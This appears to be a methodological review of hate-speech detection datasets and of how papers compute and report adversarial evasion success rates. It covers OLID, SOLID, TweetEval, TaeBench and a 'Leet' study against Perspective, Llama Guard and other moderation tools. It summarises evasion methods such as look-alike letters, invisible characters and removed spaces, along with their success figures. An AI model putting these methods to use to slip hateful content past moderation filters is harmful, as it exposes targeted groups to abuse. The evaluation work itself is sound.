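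TweetEval (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of seven tweet-classification tasks built from existing data. Its offensive-language task uses OLID. Its hate task uses the English tweets from HatEval, a 2019 competition to detect hate against women and immigrants (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, 2019).

| Collection | How tweets were found | Who labelled them | Classes and sizes |
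|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Search terms | The two researchers, with an outside reviewer | 1,972 racist, 3,383 sexist, 11,559 neither |
| Davidson and colleagues | List of hate terms | At least three crowdworkers per tweet | 1,430 hateful, 19,190 offensive, 4,163 neither |
| OLID | Keywords, half of them political | Two or three crowdworkers per tweet | Training: 4,400 offensive, 8,840 not. Test: 240 offensive, 620 not |
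| SOLID | Very common English words | Training: four models. Test: researchers, except for 2,500 harmless tweets | Training: 1,448,861 offensive, 7,640,279 not. Test: 3,002 offensive, 2,991 not |
| TweetEval, hate | Keywords, accounts of likely victims and known haters | Crowdworkers and two experts | Hateful or not: 9,000 training, 1,000 validation, 2,970 test |
| TweetEval, offensive | As OLID | As OLID | Offensive or not: 11,916 training, 1,324 validation, 860 test |

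OLID has no hate speech class. The closest is offence aimed at a group, but that includes groups defined by political affiliation. Of the 240 offensive test tweets, 78 target a group, 100 target an individual, 35 target something else, such as an organisation, and 27 are untargeted swearing. So at most about a third of the tweets that Rusert and colleagues tried to get past the detectors were hate speech.

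### Hateful, offensive or both

The released file of the collection by Davidson and colleagues has 24,783 tweets, of which 1,430 (5.8%) are labelled hateful and 19,190 offensive. Many detectors have only two classes, so researchers have to decide which one the offensive tweets belong in. If they group the offensive tweets with the hateful ones, the class to be flagged grows to 20,620 tweets, or 83.2% of the total, and 93% of that class is not hateful.

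This choice also determines what counts as an evasion:

| Change in the detector's classification | If only hate is flagged | If hate and offence are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweet, now classed as offensive | Evasion | Still flagged |
| Hateful tweet, now classed as neither | Evasion | Evasion |
| Offensive tweet, now classed as neither | Not flagged before or after | Evasion |

Suppose researchers attack 1,000 tweets from the merged class, 69 of them hateful and 931 offensive, and the detector initially classifies all of them correctly. After the attack, it labels 30 of the hateful tweets "offensive" and 5 "neither", and it labels 500 of the offensive tweets "neither". If the detector flags only hate, 35 of the 69 hateful tweets evade detection, a success rate of 51%. If it flags both classes, 505 of the 1,000 tweets evade detection, also 51%, but only 5 of those 505 are hateful.

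Published tests differ in how they treat offensive tweets. One of the word-based detectors that Gröndahl and colleagues attacked treated them as acceptable. ToxicTrap kept the three classes but counted an attack as successful only if it changed the detector's prediction to "benign".

*TCAB*, which calls the collection Hatebase, must have merged hateful and offensive tweets into one class. TextFooler succeeded about 5,000 times against the paper's three detectors, and its 83% success rate implies about 2,000 seed tweets per detector. The test split had about 2,480 tweets, but only about 140 of them would have been hateful, too few to supply those seeds.

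The choice of which classes to flag also affects accuracy before the attack. A detector that flags nothing is right 94.2% of the time if only hateful tweets should be flagged, and one that flags everything is right 83.2% of the time if the hateful and offensive classes are merged. Davidson and colleagues' logistic regression model had an overall F1 of 0.90 but caught only 61% of hateful tweets, even though its training data included the tweets it was tested on.

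### Detectors on unfamiliar collections

Gröndahl and colleagues tested six two-class detectors on four collections: Wikipedia comments, tweets from Davidson and colleagues, tweets from Waseem and Hovy, and a small set of tweets about refugees and Muslims. They scored the detectors by macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the hateful and acceptable classes. In the table, brackets mark each detector's score on the collection it was trained on.

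| Detector and training data | Wikipedia | Davidson (hate against the rest) | Waseem and Hovy | Refugees and Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Wikipedia | (0.86) | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Simple neural network, Wikipedia | (0.86) | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| CNN+GRU, Davidson | 0.11 | (0.70) | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| CNN+GRU, Waseem and Hovy | 0.14 | 0.28 | (0.83) | 0.44 |
| CNN+GRU, refugees and Muslims | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.50 | (0.81) |
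| LSTM, Waseem and Hovy | 0.23 | 0.33 | (0.78) | 0.47 |

The detectors scored 0.70 to 0.86 on their own collections. Of the 18 scores on other collections, 17 were 0.50 or lower and one was 0.51. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because the collections share too few words, or because different kinds of hate have different signs. The designs of the detectors mattered much less. When the researchers retrained each design on each collection, the best and worst never differed by more than 0.07.

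A detector can score low by flagging too little or too much. On the Davidson tweets, a detector that flags nothing has an F1 of 0 for hate and 0.97 for the rest, an average of 0.49. The detector trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims scored no higher. On the Wikipedia comments, where about 12% are personal attacks, a detector that flags everything averages 0.10. The three CNN+GRU detectors scored between 0.11 and 0.14 there, so they must have flagged most of the ordinary comments.

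Both errors distort tests that use seed texts from one collection against a detector trained on another. A detector that flags almost nothing already misses most of the seeds before the attack, and counting those misses as evasions inflates the attack's success rate. A detector that flags almost everything may seem hard to evade, and a test with only hateful seeds won't reveal its false positives. Researchers therefore need to report how the detector classified both hateful and acceptable texts from the test collection before the attack. A high success rate on one collection doesn't necessarily carry over to another, because the detector may have relied on words specific to the first.

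### What keyword searches find

Because hateful tweets are rare, researchers usually search for words that are likely to appear in them. Davidson and colleagues started with terms from Hatebase, a website where users list hate speech. They found 33,458 Twitter users whose tweets contained these terms, downloaded the users' 85.4 million tweets and sampled about 25,000 that contained a listed term. Most of these tweets weren't hateful, partly because the list included words such as "bird" and "charlie".

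Collections built by keyword search contain few of the disguised spellings that people already use, because a search for "blockhead" won't find a tweet that says "blocjhead". They also over-represent tweets whose hate depends on a conspicuous word, which are the easiest to hide from a detector because an attacker can change that word. An attack may work less well on hateful tweets with no such word, although detectors already miss more of those.

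One of the searches for OLID returned tweets that Twitter's "safe" filter had flagged. About 59% of them were offensive, the highest share for any search Zampieri and colleagues used. These tweets are poor examples of successful evasion because a filter had caught them.

Search terms can also tie a collection to particular topics and people. Waseem and Hovy searched for the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. All 1,972 tweets labelled racist in their collection came from nine users. If tweets by the same user end up in both the training and test sets, a detector can score well by learning that user's habits.

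Waseem and Hovy's own classifier relied most on fragments of words such as "Islam" and "Muslim" to detect racism, but these words also appear in harmless tweets. Misspelling the name of the religion might get a racist tweet past such a classifier with the abuse left intact. That would count as evasion, but it wouldn't show whether misspelling the name also works against a detector that recognises the abuse itself.

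Most of these collections also contain a far higher share of hateful tweets than Twitter does. About 10% of the tweets collected for HatEval were hateful, but Basile and colleagues raised the share to 42% in the test set to balance the classes. The hypothetical detector from the first section would have 92% precision on that test set, but less than 5% at the rate of hate Tonneau and colleagues measured on Twitter.

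### Why SOLID's test tweets are easy

Rosenthal and colleagues tried to avoid keyword bias by searching for the 20 most common English function words, such as "the" and "of". Four models trained on OLID then labelled nine million of the tweets and classed 16% as offensive, although Rosenthal and colleagues say that fewer than 3% of randomly selected tweets are offensive. They left out tweets with links, which are less often offensive, but that may not explain the whole difference. The models probably also mislabelled many harmless tweets as offensive.

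People labelled the offensive tweets in the test set, but the models' scores determined which tweets the labellers saw. All four models had already classed 2,857 of the 3,002 offensive test tweets (95%) as offensive. This probably explains why the main detectors that Rusert and colleagues tested caught nearly all of these tweets before the attack.

Most of these tweets are also offensive because of swearing, so an attack on SOLID largely tests whether swear words can be hidden. On the tweets that the models had classified with high confidence, a list of 22 curse words had an F1 of 0.936, close to BERT's 0.983. On the harder tweets, the list scored 0.580, slightly better than BERT. Nearly half of the offensive test tweets contain only untargeted profanity, and just 349 target a group.

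The test set is also a weak basis for measuring false positives, because 2,500 of its 2,991 harmless tweets got that label from the models' high-confidence predictions and nobody checked them by hand.

### Disagreement among labellers

People often disagree about whether a tweet is hateful. Researchers usually measure their agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

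κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of texts on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each person calls 5% of tweets hateful, pₑ is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. Agreement on 92% of the tweets then gives a kappa of only 0.16, because nearly all of that agreement could be due to chance.

Waseem and Hovy reported a kappa of 0.84 between their labels and those of an outside reviewer, a student of gender studies. Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, then had activists and crowdworkers label 6,909 tweets, 2,876 of which were also in the earlier collection. Their agreement with the earlier labels averaged 0.14. In most of the disagreements, the new labellers found no hate in tweets that Waseem and Hovy had called racist or sexist. However, only 96 of the shared tweets had either of those labels, so the 0.14 average depends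 on few hateful tweets.

Crowdworkers' majority votes agreed poorly with the activists' labels (0.34), but agreement rose to 0.70 when the crowdworkers were unanimous. Unanimous labels may be better for choosing seed texts, but they leave few tweets. In the sample from Davidson and colleagues, labellers unanimously called only 1.3% of the tweets hateful, about a quarter of the share that a majority called hateful.

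Part of the disagreement depends on who does the labelling. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), 109 crowdworkers labelled tweets for sexism. Their political views, personalities and sexist attitudes affected how well they agreed with experts and how many tweets they called hateful. Davidson and colleagues' labellers tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive. A sexist tweet that gets past a detector may therefore count as a successful evasion in Waseem and Hovy's collection but not in that of Davidson and colleagues.

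Labels can also be biased against a dialect. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained detectors on five collections of tweets and compared their results on African-American and Standard American English. They found systematic racial bias in all five. An attack test that uses such labels may count an evasion when a detector stops flagging a tweet that was never hateful.

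In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), three researchers relabelled texts for three tasks and also had trouble agreeing on hate speech. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.71 for sentiment about a topic, 0.68 for stance and 0.52 for hate speech.

### Wrong labels

Some labels are mistakes. Davidson and colleagues found that their hateful class included a tweet that only complained about curiosity and another that objected to a sports team's racist name. They suspect that labellers skimmed the tweets for bad words.

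In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a detector disagreed with 597 of the 1,922 test labels in HateXplain, a crowd-labelled collection. Two researchers reviewed these cases and judged 335 of the labels problematic, or 17% of the whole test set. They did not review labels that the detector matched, so they would have missed any errors there. Other reviewers might also have judged some cases differently, because the boundary between hate and offence is unclear.

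*Digital Guardians* (2025) reports a smaller check, in which four people relabelled 91 comments from German newspaper sites. The sample wasn't limited to a detector's apparent errors. Each person disagreed with 16 to 26 of the existing labels, but all four agreed that a label was wrong in only 5 cases. They also marked between 18 and 45 comments as impossible to judge reliably without more context. Tweets taken out of their conversations are often hard to judge for the same reason.

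Label errors can raise an attack's reported success rate. Suppose a detector flags 80 tweets that a collection labels hateful, but 10 of them are actually harmless. An attack then gets 20 of the 70 hateful tweets and 8 of the 10 harmless ones past the detector. The reported success rate is 28/80, or 35%, while the rate for the hateful tweets alone is 20/70, or 29%. Harmless tweets may well be easier to get past a detector, since it will often have flagged them with less confidence.

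### Old and missing tweets

HatEval shows how quickly a detector can become outdated. On TweetEval's hate task, which uses HatEval's data, a RoBERTa model with extra training on tweets had a macro-averaged F1 of 77.8% on the validation set but only 52.3% on the test set. On the offensive task, the same model scored 77.2% on the validation set and 80.5% on the test set. Barbieri and colleagues say the hate score fell mainly because HatEval's organisers collected the sets at different times, which changed the mix of topics.

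Other detectors also did poorly on HatEval's test tweets. The system in *CiTIUS-COLE at SemEval-2019 Task 5* fell from about 81% on the training data to 36% on the official test, though overfitting may explain some of the drop. The best English entry reached only 65%. Detectors therefore misclassify many of these tweets before an attack alters them.

Researchers still use these collections. *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025) trained its detector on OLID, whose political search terms included "MAGA" and "antifa". The repository for the Davidson tweets, *hate speech and offensive language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017), is no longer actively maintained, and users are advised to read the problems others have reported. An attack that works on these tweets may depend on slang, targets and spellings that have since changed.

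Some collections also shrink as tweets disappear. Waseem and Hovy published the tweets' identification numbers instead of their text, so later researchers could download only those still online. The version that Gröndahl and colleagues used in 2018 had 15,809 tweets, 1,105 fewer than the original, probably because tweets had been deleted. The losses were similar for racist or sexist tweets (6.4%) and for the others (6.6%), so they barely changed the balance of classes. But attacks tested on the same named collection may have used different tweets, depending on when researchers downloaded them.

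SOLID was also released as tweet IDs, so that deleted tweets would drop out. This respects people who delete their posts but makes experiments harder to repeat. Other collections aren't available at all. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) found only 16 of the 28 hate-speech collections it reviewed to be publicly available online.

### Seed texts from the training data

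Some attack tests use tweets the detector was trained on. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* took 1,000 seed tweets from the training set of TweetEval's offensive task and attacked a RoBERTa model trained on that task. A detector usually classifies its training texts more accurately and confidently than new ones, which can hide errors it would make on new tweets and may make the attack look harder than it would be in practice. But if the detector has memorised exact wordings, a small change could have an unusually large effect, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

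Keeping the training and test sets separate, and attacking only test texts as *TCAB* did, avoids testing a detector on texts it was trained on. This overlap is harder to rule out for large language models. The text and labels of the Davidson tweets have been in a public file for years, and the web pages used to train a model may have included them.

### What a better collection would contain

A good test collection for evasion would contain recent posts, including some drawn at random, with enough of the surrounding conversation for people to judge each post. Its labels would separate hate from other offence and record the target. It would also keep each labeller's answer so that researchers could set aside disputed posts. The training and test posts would come from different authors and periods.

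A collection for testing evasion would pair each hateful post with altered versions, including some written by people. It would also need acceptable posts altered in the same ways, because otherwise a detector that flags every odd spelling would look robust. Researchers could calculate a success rate only if the collection included alterations that failed as well as those that worked.

*TCAB* comes closer than the older collections. It pairs the Davidson tweets with about 37,000 altered versions from 12 attacks on three detectors. The attacks altered only toxic tweets that the detectors had classified correctly, and people checked a sample of the results. But *TCAB* was built to help identify which attack altered a text, so it keeps only the alterations that worked. The original tweets are also old and mostly offensive rather than hateful, and the alterations were made by software.

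Newer datasets have some of the missing features. HateCheck includes both disguised hate and acceptable sentences, but they were written for the test. *SinoGlyphBench* comes closest to this design because it includes altered versions of acceptable posts as well as harmful ones, but it covers only Chinese. The tweets from Tonneau and colleagues' audit are the best of these for measuring how many harmless posts a detector flags, but they come from a single day and have no matched altered versions.

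## How success rates come to count texts that were already misclassified

Detectors miss many hateful and offensive tweets before anyone alters them. The main detectors that Rusert and colleagues attacked, for example, missed 31% to 39% of OLID's unaltered offensive test tweets. If researchers alter all the hateful or offensive tweets and count every one that the detector then misses, the total includes misses that the attack didn't cause. Some published success rates include texts that were already misclassified and others leave them out, so two papers can report very different rates for the same attack.

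### Three rates

Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 hateful posts. The attacker leaves those 20 unchanged, because they already evade detection, and alters the other 80. The detector then misses 24 of the 80.

| Rate | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial miss rate, *m* | Share of hateful texts that the detector misses before any alteration | 20/100 = 20% |
| Attack success rate, *s* | Share of the initially detected hateful texts that it misses after alteration | 24/80 = 30% |
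| Final miss rate, *f* | Share of all hateful texts that it misses after the attack | 44/100 = 44% |

The three rates are linked. Out of N hateful texts, the detector misses mN at the start and catches (1 − m)N. The attack gets a share s of the caught texts through, which adds (1 − m)sN misses. Dividing the total by N gives

f = m + (1 − m)s

If the attack does nothing, s is zero and f equals m. Reporting f as the success rate would therefore give the attack a 20% success rate in this example, and 60% against a detector that already misses 60% of hateful posts.

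A reader can also turn the formula around to find s when a paper gives only the miss rates before and after the attack:

s = (f − m) / (1 − m)

This works only if the texts that the detector missed at the start stayed missed.

### Four results from one run

TextAttack's developers publish the results of an attack on a neural network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The attack, DeepWordBug, misspells important words. Of the 200 reviews in the run, the model misclassified 43 before the attack. TextAttack skipped those and attacked the other 157, changing the model's decision on 128 and failing on 29.

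| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 128/157 | 81.5% |
| Share of all reviews that the attack turned into errors | 128/200 | 64% |
| Share of all reviews misclassified in the end | (43 + 128)/200 | 85.5% |
| Accuracy under attack | 29/200 | 14.5% |

The developers report the 81.5% and the 14.5%. All four results are correct, but calling the 85.5% a success rate would credit the attack with 43 errors that the model made without it, a quarter of all the errors. The run doesn't measure evasion, but the same arithmetic applies when a detector misses hateful texts.

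Some papers instead divide the accuracy after an attack by the accuracy before it. Here that gives 14.5/78.5, or 18.5%, which is 1 − s. In the overview by Chai and colleagues, one attack on a hate-speech detector has a ratio of 0.7, which would mean a success rate of 30%. The attack on ALBERT that cut accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1% would have a success rate of about 86%. Both conversions assume that the attacks did not alter texts that were already misclassified.

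Query counts can be unclear in the same way. TextAttack's documentation gives an average of 32.7 queries for "the 157 successful attacks", although only 128 succeeded. A reader can't tell whether the average includes the 29 failures, which would probably have taken more queries.

### Two detectors with the same final miss rate

A final miss rate doesn't show why the detector missed the texts. The two hypothetical detectors below receive the same 1,000 hateful posts, and each has a final miss rate of 43%.

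| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed before the attack | 50 | 400 |
| Caught, then altered | 950 | 600 |
| Missed only after alteration | 380 | 30 |
| Missed in the end | 430 | 430 |
| *m* | 5% | 40% |
| *s* | 40% | 5% |
| *f* | 43% | 43% |

The developers of detector B should first train it to recognise more hate speech, because it missed 400 of its 430 posts before any words were altered. Detector A already recognises nearly all the posts in their original form, so its developers would gain more by defending it against alterations. If a paper reported only the 43%, neither team would know which problem to work on.

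Reporting only s would also be misleading, because the two success rates describe different posts. Detector B seems far more robust because the attack fails on 19 out of 20 posts, but that rate covers only the 600 posts it caught. Those may be the most blatant ones, such as posts with several insults, all of which an attacker has to hide to get the post through.

Suppose detector A caught the same 600 posts as detector B and, like detector B, lost 30 of them to the attack. It also caught 350 subtler posts, but missed all of them once they were altered, which brings its losses to 380. The two detectors were equally robust on the posts they both caught. The attack's success rate is higher against detector A only because of the 350 posts that detector B never caught. Detector A is the better detector, since it catches those posts when their writers don't alter them.

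A fair comparison therefore needs all three rates for each detector, plus the success rate on the texts that every detector caught before alteration. The HateBench attacks used only such texts, so their success rates for Perspective, OpenAI and TweetHate cover the same posts. But this kind of sample leaves out texts that are harder to detect, and adding one weak detector to the comparison can shrink the sample considerably.

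### When an alteration helps the detector

The formula for f assumes that the detector will continue to miss any text it already misses. Chai and colleagues argue that an attacker has no reason to alter a text that already gets through. That is true of attackers who can check whether a text gets through before altering it, but most people posting on a social network can't, and they may alter a post that would have passed.

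Changing a word in an abusive post that the detector already misses can make the detector flag it. The invented word-based detector has no weight for "numpty", so it gives "you are a numpty" a score of 0.12 and lets it through. Replacing "numpty" with "dunce", which has a weight of 4, raises the score to 0.88, and the detector flags the post.

Let r, the recovery rate, be the share of initially missed texts that the detector catches after alteration. The final miss rate is then

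f = m(1 − r) + (1 − m)s

and the attack success rate is

s = (f − m + mr) / (1 − m)

In one experiment, Rusert and colleagues attacked NULI, a detector built on BERT, but used a different detector to choose the substitute words, so some of the tweets they altered may have been ones that NULI already missed. NULI flagged 61% of OLID's offensive tweets before the attack and 44% after it, so the share it missed rose from 39% (m) to 56% (f).

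If NULI recovered none of the tweets it had missed, s is (0.56 − 0.39)/0.61, or 28%. If it recovered a fifth of them, s is 41%, because the attack must have got more of the detected tweets through to reach the same total. The published figures therefore support a success rate of at least 28%. Accuracy also fell by 17 percentage points, and 56% of the tweets passed, but most of that 56% may be tweets that NULI would have missed without the attack.

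Altering a tweet can make a detector catch it after missing the original. When Rusert and colleagues added a space after every character, or removed all the spaces, NULI's accuracy on the same tweets rose from 61% to 67%. NULI must have caught at least 6 of every 39 tweets it had originally missed, or about 15%, and more if the changes also made it miss some it had caught before. Both changes had the same effect, probably because NULI's word segmenter restored the word boundaries either way.

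The uncertainty about s is smaller when a detector misses few tweets before the attack. In a similar attack on SOLID with the same pair of detectors, NULI's accuracy fell from 96% to 63%. For that attack, s would be 39% if NULI then correctly classified every tweet it had originally missed, and 34% if it still missed them all. On OLID, the corresponding values are 92% and 28%.

The choice of measure can also reverse the comparison between these two collections. Accuracy fell by 33 points on SOLID and 17 on OLID, so the attack looks more effective on SOLID. But 56% of OLID's tweets went undetected after the attack, compared with only 37% of SOLID's, because NULI had missed so many of OLID's tweets before the attack.

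### Definitions in published studies

Many researchers attack only texts that the model has classified correctly. Bespalov and colleagues follow this rule for ToxicTrap and remark that attacking a text makes no sense if the detector already gets it wrong. The rule is also common outside text. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that combine sound with other inputs, uses it so that the success rate is not "inflated by baseline model errors".

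This rule measures the attack separately from the detector's earlier mistakes, but the resulting success rate doesn't show how good the detector was. ToxicTrap's success rate was 99.3% against its first comment detector, which had missed 40% of toxic comments before the attack, so the final miss rate was 99.6%. Against the tweet detector, which had missed only 3%, a success rate of 72.2% gives a final miss rate of 73%. When an attack almost always works, the initial miss rate barely affects the final one, but it still matters to a platform whose users mostly don't alter their posts.

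*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) therefore reports two measures. One is the success rate on samples that the model first classified correctly, and the other is its accuracy on all samples after the attack. If m is the initial error rate, this accuracy equals

(1 − m)(1 − s)

A model can thus do badly under attack because it made many errors to begin with, because it is easy to fool, or both.

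*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) compares four automated attacks with crowdworkers, who were asked to replace words in film reviews so that a sentiment model would misclassify them. It defines the success rate more broadly, as the share of all altered reviews that the model misclassified afterwards. By this measure, the crowdworkers succeeded with 83 of 170 reviews (48.8%).

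The model was 93.8% accurate on the full test set, so it probably misclassified some of the 170 reviews before anyone changed them. The published rates for three of the automated attacks, 38.2%, 43.0% and 99.4%, all fit a total of 165 reviews, but no whole number of reviews out of 170 gives 43.0%. Mozes and colleagues ran these attacks with TextAttack, which skips texts that the model already gets wrong, so the model probably misclassified five of the original reviews.

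If all five misclassified reviews counted as successes for the crowdworkers, their success rate on the remaining reviews was 78/165, or 47.3%, only 1.5 points below the published rate. Including texts that were already misclassified changes the success rate little when the model is this accurate, but many hate-speech detectors are less accurate.

*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) reports miss rates as success rates. Zhu and colleagues generated altered texts by attacking three detectors of their own, then ran those texts through four other moderation tools. They call the share of altered texts that a tool missed the "attack success rate" against that tool. They chose seed texts that their own detectors caught, but didn't check whether the four other tools caught them too. Each rate may therefore include texts whose original versions the tool already missed.

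An appendix to the paper reports how often three of the tools missed unaltered toxic texts from the same sources. The tools are Detoxify, an open-source detector; Llama Guard, a language model that Meta released for moderation; and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that here used OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

| Tool | Texts | Missed, unaltered | Missed, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Wikipedia comments | 9.1% | 36.2% |
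| Detoxify | Tweets | 17.8% | 36.1% |
| OpenAI text-moderation | Wikipedia comments | 24.1% | 21.7% |
| OpenAI text-moderation | Tweets | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Llama Guard | Wikipedia comments | 43.8% | 77.2% |
| Llama Guard | Tweets | 26.8% | 67.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails | Wikipedia comments | Not given | 8.9% |
| NeMo Guardrails | Tweets | Not given | 7.3% |

The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 77% for the altered texts. The 77% is for Llama Guard on comments, and Llama Guard missed 44% of toxic comments before any alteration. If the altered texts had been a representative sample of those toxic comments, and Llama Guard had still missed all the ones it missed before, the alterations would have made it miss about 59% of the comments it had originally detected.

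OpenAI's tool missed 21.7% of the altered comments, which the paper counts as the attack's success rate, but it missed 24.1% of the original comments. Zhu and colleagues write that miss rates are higher for altered texts than for the originals, which is true of the other five comparisons but not of this one.

The drop doesn't prove that the alterations helped OpenAI's detector. The unaltered set contains all the toxic comments, but the altered texts come only from comments that Zhu and colleagues' own detector had caught, which were probably easier for OpenAI's detector to catch too. Zhu and colleagues also removed altered texts that other models classified as no longer toxic. Both steps would lower the miss rate on altered texts, so the increases for the other tools may understate the attack's effect. To check this, Zhu and colleagues would have to run each tool on the original versions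 of the altered texts.

A detector can also have a low miss rate because it flags too many harmless texts. NeMo Guardrails had the lowest miss rate on altered toxic texts, but it also flagged 60% of the harmless comments that Zhu and colleagues had altered to look toxic to their own detectors. Llama Guard, which had the highest miss rate, flagged only 3.5% of them.

### The "Leet" study

*All You Need is "Leet"* has a different problem, because its definition of success can count a detector's failure to return any score as an evasion. Kahu and Ahuja wrote the paper for a course at Virginia Tech. They posted it in 2025, but its latest references date from 2019, so its results probably apply to the version of Perspective available then.

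The study used 20,705 tweets from 2014 and 2015, which other researchers had labelled by the group each tweet expresses hatred of. These groups include religions and ethnicities, but also "slow people" and "drunk people". The study tested Perspective and HateSonar, an open-source detector trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset.

For most of the attacks, Kahu and Ahuja first had to find the most toxic words in each tweet. They tried using Perspective to score every word as a separate sentence, but the results often didn't match their own judgement. Removing each word in turn, as in a greedy search, worked better. The same method gave poor results with HateSonar, so they used the words found with Perspective for both detectors.

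Some attacks misspelt the most toxic words, inserted invisible characters in them, or replaced their letters with look-alikes (which the paper calls leetspeak). Another attack replaced every space with an underscore, and another removed the spaces. Kahu and Ahuja also tested two combinations of attacks.

A tweet counted as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.66. The main measure, the category shift, is the share of all tweets in the collection that went from toxic to a lower category. The "modified" shift also counts every tweet for which Perspective returned no score. For those tweets, it returned a message that it needed more training data for the language, probably because so many letters came from other alphabets.

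| Attack | Perspective: shift | Perspective: no score | Perspective: modified shift | HateSonar: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 31.2% | 0 | 31.2% | 20.9% |
| Invisible characters | 46.9% | 2.0% | 48.9% | 40.6% |
| Look-alike letters | 57.2% | 16.0% | 73.2% | 47.7% |
| Underscores | 78.5% | 0 | 78.5% | 67.2% |
| Spaces removed | 79.8% | 3.6% | 83.4% | 48.3% |
| Invisible characters and look-alikes | 49.7% | 33.9% | 83.6% | 47.8% |
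| Underscores and look-alikes | 79.8% | 7.0% | 86.8% | 68.2% |

According to the abstract, the best attack evades detection for 86.8% of hateful text. Seven percentage points of that come from tweets that Perspective did not score. Counting unscored tweets as successes has a larger effect on the combination of invisible characters and look-alikes, raising its success rate from 49.7% to 83.6%. This moves the combination from 30 points below removing spaces to slightly above it.

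The refusals also make the best combination look more useful than it was. Adding look-alike letters to underscores raised the ordinary shift by only about one point on either detector, and almost all of the apparent gain on Perspective came from tweets with no score.

Whether a refusal helps the attacker depends on how the website handles unscored posts. If the site publishes everything its detector doesn't flag, the tweet would get through. If it sends unscored posts to a moderator, the tweet would get more attention than an ordinary post, and if it blocks them, the tweet would be stopped. Kahu and Ahuja didn't test a website, so they couldn't know which would happen. They also added refused tweets to the total whether or not Perspective had rated the original as toxic.

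Two other choices affect the results in opposite directions. A tweet whose score fell from 0.70 to 0.60 counted as a success, although a site with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag it. The shift divides by all tweets, including those that Perspective hadn't rated toxic, which couldn't shift. This makes the shift lower than s.

The published figures still put limits on s. Removing the spaces shifted 79.8% of the tweets from toxic to non-toxic, so Perspective must have rated at least that share toxic at the start. The success rate of removing spaces, leaving out refusals, was therefore between 79.8% and 100%. For misspellings it was between 31% and 39%, and for invisible characters with look-alikes between 50% and 62%.

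The study provides little evidence about whether readers would still understand the tweets. Kahu and Ahuja showed examples to their classmates, who all agreed that the altered sentences were still hateful, but the researchers did no larger test.

Kahu and Ahuja also ran the altered sentences from Hosseini and colleagues' 2017 study through Perspective, and the sentences now received high scores. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues had already found that most of these scores had risen. The same texts can evidently give an attack a different success rate when they are scored again later.

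### When the detector changes between measurements

All the formulas above assume that the same detector scores the texts before and after alteration. Researchers can't be sure of that with an online service. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how much Perspective had changed by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. Its creators had scored this collection of about 100,000 sentence openings, used to test language models, before September 2020.

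When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the openings, the number with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Their paper reports this as a 49% decrease, but its counts give 46%. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The drop was larger among the highest-scoring texts. The number of complete sentences scoring at least 0.75 fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

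Suppose someone tested an attack on the toxic openings by comparing the published 2020 scores for the originals with new scores for the altered versions. An attack that changed nothing would get nearly half of the openings past Perspective. Scoring both versions on the same day avoids most of this problem.

Perspective could also change within months. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts written by models in HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models, when it had been running for about half a year. The main toxicity result changed for 13 of the 37 models, and one model moved from 35th place to 23rd. The researchers found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the largest changes.

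Hartmann and colleagues show how many studies this could affect. In their survey, 83 papers evaluated Perspective itself and 140 used its scores as a measuring tool. Of these 140 papers, 50 studied online discussions, 29 filtered training data for language models and 61 tested what language models write. The remaining 18 papers in the survey were critiques. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a full list of changes or letting users choose a fixed version, so the date on which researchers scored a text is often the only clue to which version they used.

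The survey also cites large differences in how well Perspective recognises abuse in different languages. In one test, it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. At almost any threshold, Perspective would miss the Hindi word even if it were unaltered. If a study of altered Hindi posts didn't report m, it could easily count such misses as successful attacks.

Replications face the same difficulty. Becker and colleagues couldn't tell whether Perspective's model had changed since the first HateBench experiments. TextFooler's success rate on the original texts was 96.6% both times, so there is little sign that any change affected those texts. But nobody will be able to repeat the test once Perspective closes, and Jigsaw planned to stop handling new access requests in February 2026.

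Moving to another online service doesn't solve the problem. Hartmann and colleagues point out that users reach OpenAI's current moderation model through a name ending in "latest", and that OpenAI may change the model behind it. They recommend open models with clear version numbers for new projects. Researchers who have to use an online service can follow another of Pozzobon and colleagues' suggestions and rescore a fixed set of texts each time to check whether the detector has changed.

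### A reporting checklist

Most of the confusion would disappear if papers published four counts for the hateful texts in a test. In this invented example, the attacker alters all 1,000 texts:

| | Caught after alteration | Missed after alteration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Missed before | 20 | 180 | 200 |
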